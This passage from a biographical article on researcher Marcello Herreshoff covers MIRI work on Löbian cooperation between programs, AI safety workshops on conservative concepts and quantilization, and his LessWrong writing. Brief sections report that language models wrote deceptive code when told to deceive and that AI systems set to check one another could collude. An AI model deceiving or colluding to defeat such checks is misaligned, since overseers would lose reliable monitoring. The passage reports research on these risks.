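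Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though the reason is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it would seem equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. But suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program will then find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate. This shows that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and arithmetic is strong enough to prove this about the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that kept an agent from trusting its successor, arithmetic then also proves that both cooperate. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

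The two FairBots can use different programming languages, and even different systems of axioms, provided the systems have enough in common. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could defect and take the extra dollar. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires two proofs before it cooperates:

- a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot; and
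- a proof, in arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because it defects against an unconditional defector. Proving this requires knowing that arithmetic contains no false proof that the defector cooperates, so PrudentBot needs the extra axiom. PrudentBot passes its own test for the same reason, so it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

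Barasz and colleagues use the example of a cold to address the concern that taking advantage of an unconditional cooperator is unfair. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated and put the patient in the hospital, where it might have caused an outbreak, but it didn't. Formally, the patient and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus has cooperated, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. The example shows that a program does not deserve cooperation merely because its moves fit a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not settle how to treat an unconditional cooperator that has interests of its own.

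No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because an opponent could reward any feature at all, such as cooperating with an unconditional defector. The six authors answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, because real agents do not exchange source code with perfect reliability and the search for proofs could take impossibly long.

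### What others have done with the cooperation result

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. How high it must be is an open problem, which Levine poses in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians new to the field.

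In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They also settled how the limited FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. This is because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Also in 2026, Berns used Lean to check the original theory, which sets no limit on the length of proofs.

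Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. For ten rounds, each model read its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python. Some models came close to a program equilibrium, and some wrote deceptive code when told to deceive. This setup is closer to how real AI systems might deal with each other, but the programs mostly inspected each other's code and lacked FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

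Cooperation between AI systems can also be harmful. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and that the systems could collude. In their simulations, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. People who set up such checks may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

### Who contributed what

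Christiano had the original idea for the probability paper and presented the work at Harvard in October 2013, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). The cooperation paper built on earlier work by LaVictoire, who also announced the paper on LessWrong. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and the authors reproduced his proof with his permission. Their additions included PrudentBot and a general theory of programs like it.

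The order of names does not show what Herreshoff contributed. The full cooperation paper lists its six authors alphabetically. The shorter version puts LaVictoire first and Herreshoff last, but groups some authors by employer. Two of the six wrote a program that checked the results. The paper does not name them, but one was presumably Bárász, whose email address contains the username they posted it under.

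Yudkowsky's description of the first workshop is the most specific account of Herreshoff's work at these meetings. He wrote that all four participants spent the week disproving versions of Christiano's idea, but he didn't say which versions Herreshoff disproved.

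## What did he do at Google and at MIRI after 2014?

Herreshoff did the workshop research while working at Google, which MIRI listed as his affiliation at every workshop he attended from November 2012 to December 2016. When MIRI hired him in 2017, it wrote that he had spent five years at Google as a software engineer and had gained a background in machine learning, so he must have started there in about 2012. MIRI did not say which products he worked on.

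He had also worked at Quixey, a start-up that made a search engine for apps, presumably before Google, since he went from Google to MIRI. In a LessWrong comment, he called Quixey a great place to work and said he had left mainly to have more time and mental energy for his own thoughts and projects. The comment's account, "Marcello", is almost certainly his, because its owner links to a program he wrote and keeps on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name mherreshoff.

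### Three workshops in late 2016

MIRI does not list Herreshoff at any workshop between May 2014 and October 2016, although for four meetings in early summer 2016 it named only the institutions taking part. He then attended three workshops in Berkeley within six weeks.

Two of the workshops, on October 21–23 and December 1–3, belonged to a new series on machine learning and AI safety. The first had eight participants and the second ten, and Yudkowsky and Taylor attended both. The participants looked for long-term safety problems that researchers could already study in existing machine learning systems. The earlier research on proof and probability had instead dealt with idealized agents that nobody could build.

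Participants at both workshops discussed conservative concepts. Suppose an AI has learned from photographs what a chair is, and someone asks it to build one. If it searches for the object that its learned concept rates highest, it may find something unlike any chair in the photographs, because the concept is unreliable far from the examples. A conservative concept would accept only objects that closely resemble known chairs. Participants at the October workshop also discussed what happens when an AI's categories differ from people's, how to remove chosen information from an AI's internal representation of its data, and "Task AGI", Yudkowsky's term for a powerful general AI that carries out limited jobs and has no open-ended goals of its own.

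In December the group compared two ways of keeping an AI from pushing an imperfect score too far. Regularization subtracts a penalty from the score, such as one for behaving unlike a person. A large enough score can outweigh the penalty, even if the score is mistaken. Quantilization, which Taylor had proposed, ranks the actions a person might take by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 percent. The AI is then at most 100 times as likely as the person to take any given action, so it causes at most 100 times as much harm on average. This limit is reassuring only if the person's average harm is very low.

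The December group also discussed generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learns to exploit the second one's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimizes for it. The group also discussed how representing words and images in the same numerical space can let a system recognize a kind of object it has never seen.

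The workshop of November 11–13 was the ninth in the older series on logic, probability and reflection. Most of its thirteen participants had attended earlier ones. They discussed how an AI could explore a complicated environment without doing damage, and how predicting a human differs from predicting HCH, Christiano's thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies, and so on without end. A system could learn to predict a person by observing one, but it would have no HCH to observe.

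They also asked which decision theory an agent would end up with if it could rewrite its own. If an agent with a standard theory expects to face the predictor with the coin, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay the $10. But it has no such reason if the predictor has already examined it, because by the standard theory nothing it does now can change that prediction. The rewritten agent would therefore treat predictors differently depending on when they made their predictions, which is not quite what updateless decision theory recommends.

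MIRI's short summaries do not attribute any of these ideas to particular participants, so Herreshoff's part in the discussions is unknown.

### Research fellow at MIRI

On March 31, 2017, MIRI announced that it had hired Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat as research fellows. Both came from Google, where Eisenstat had worked on building deep learning models automatically. They were to start in the first two weeks of April. Apart from an assistant fellowship in mid-2016, they were MIRI's first new research fellows since 2015.

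MIRI listed Herreshoff's research interests as logical uncertainty and the design of reflective agents. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic or mathematics already settles. For example, the trillionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but someone who has not computed it can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent. The 2013 paper on probabilistic logic does not cover this case, because a reasoner with coherent probabilities already knows every digit. A realistic theory has to cover a reasoner that has not yet found the proof, as logical induction does. The main author of that theory was Scott Garrabrant, who attended all three of the late 2016 workshops.

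Reflective agents reason about their own reasoning, including that of their future versions. Examples are the self-modifying AI in Herreshoff's paper with Yudkowsky and FairBot playing against a copy of itself.

It is not publicly known whether Herreshoff pursued these interests at MIRI. MIRI does not list him at any of its workshops in 2017 or 2018, and no paper from his time there appears to carry his name. MIRI had begun new lines of research that involved building software, and in 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping its results private by default. In *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI wrote that the private share of its 2018 research was larger than Garrabrant had expected.

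The public results in that review include work on both of Herreshoff's old subjects, but MIRI credits none of it to him. One study is about a Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs lose points for examining each other. Eisenstat solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that use logical induction. MIRI warned that its list was not a good guide to its overall progress, and the list is an equally poor guide to any one employee's work.

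At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research behind the privacy policy had largely failed, and in early 2024 it put public communication and policy ahead of research. As of December 2024, MIRI's *Our Team* page listed Eisenstat among the research staff but not Herreshoff. MIRI called that list non-exhaustive, so he may have left or just not been listed. No announcement of a departure or a later job has turned up.

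### What he has written himself

Herreshoff's best-known contribution to LessWrong is probably a browser script that hides the author and score of every comment. He offered it to readers in an early post, *LessWrong anti-kibitzer*. He suspected that he and others voted for comments because they were already popular or written by someone prominent. After trying the script, he found that some comments he had taken for Yudkowsky's were by other people, and that people he had been too quick to dismiss as trolls had made good arguments. Some readers objected that knowing the author helps them judge where a post is likely to be weak. The site later built the feature in, and when a redesign dropped it, Herreshoff wrote a new version that was working in May 2020. It gives each hidden author a colored bar so readers can still follow who is replying to whom.

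He also posted *On Need-Sets*, which is unrelated to AI and describes what he called a toy theory of motivation. In his theory, a person's need-set is everything that has to seem true for the person to feel all right. When something in it is missing, the person becomes frantic and grabs the first acceptable solution, a response that helped people escape lions but is less useful now. Herreshoff suggested that gratitude and Stoic exercises help by keeping the set small. He thought that pleasant false beliefs can also get into it, and that people then develop blind spots to protect them. When a reader pointed out that dwelling on why something is good might increase one's attachment to it, he agreed and revised his account to say that gratitude also involves acknowledging that the good thing did not have to happen.

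Some comments on the account contain research mathematics. One gives a result from discussions with "Sam, Scott, and Jack", presumably Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Jack Gallagher, who were all at the November 2016 workshop. Its place among his other comments suggests that he wrote it in 2017 or somewhat earlier.

Suppose every point in a space X is an agent. Each agent meets one opponent, also from X, and cooperates with some probability between 0 and 1. A small change in the opponent can change this probability only slightly, and nearby agents must behave similarly. The problem is whether X can contain an agent for every continuous way of responding to opponents.

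Without the requirement of continuity, the answer is no. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument describes a response that no agent can have, which is to treat each agent differently from how that agent treats itself. An agent with this response would have to treat itself differently from how it treats itself. But making the response continuous would require a continuous rule that changes every probability, and no such rule exists. For example, halving leaves 0 unchanged, and subtracting from 1 leaves one half unchanged. So when continuity is required, the argument does not rule out a suitable X, though it does not provide one.

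Herreshoff showed that it would be enough to find a space with two properties:

- every continuous transformation of X into itself is represented by some point of X, in a continuous way; and
- X contains a copy of the interval from 0 to 1, together with a continuous map that sends all of X into that copy and leaves the copy's own points where they are.

Any continuous way of responding to opponents has values in the interval, which lies inside X. It is therefore also a transformation of X into itself, and some point of X represents it. Each agent is defined to respond by carrying out the transformation it represents and then applying the map. For the agent at that point, the map doesn't change the values, because they are already in the interval, so the agent responds to opponents in the original way.

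The proof is short but leaves open the hard part, finding such a space. Herreshoff pointed to a paper in which Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela solved a similar problem for partially ordered sets. He was reading it to see whether he could adapt their construction, which did not seem to carry over directly.

His fullest public statement about modern AI is a reply to a March 2023 Twitter thread by Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. People had begun to picture language models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, with the chatbot's friendly personality as a mask. Evans compared a model's output to an average of many faces. Herreshoff thought the thread described the personality that training aims for and the layers of the network, but not how one gives rise to the other. He thought nobody had much idea how the many small computations learned by those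 layers add up to a personality. He suspected there would be no easy explanation, and wrote that he would be relieved to be wrong.

He also thought the comparison with faces failed for a more specific reason. Nearly every photograph of a face includes a nose, so the nose of an averaged face is based closely on real ones. But the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of twenty words, far more than any training data could cover. A model therefore has to extrapolate, and how it does so matters when users try something unexpected. He wrote that if language models are like averaged faces, they are faces that will "readily fall apart into Shoggoths" when someone looks from an unusual angle.

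The count by itself does not show that a model will extrapolate badly. Almost all those sequences are gibberish that nobody would type, and a model may have learned rules that work well on the rest. But good performance on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about performance on strange ones. Herreshoff discussed an example in another comment. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In Go, a group of stones that surrounds two separate empty spaces is safe from capture. As Herreshoff understood the post he was commenting on, KataGo had learned only a flawed approximation of this rule. An opponent could exploit the flaw by building a small, safe group that the program misjudged as dead.
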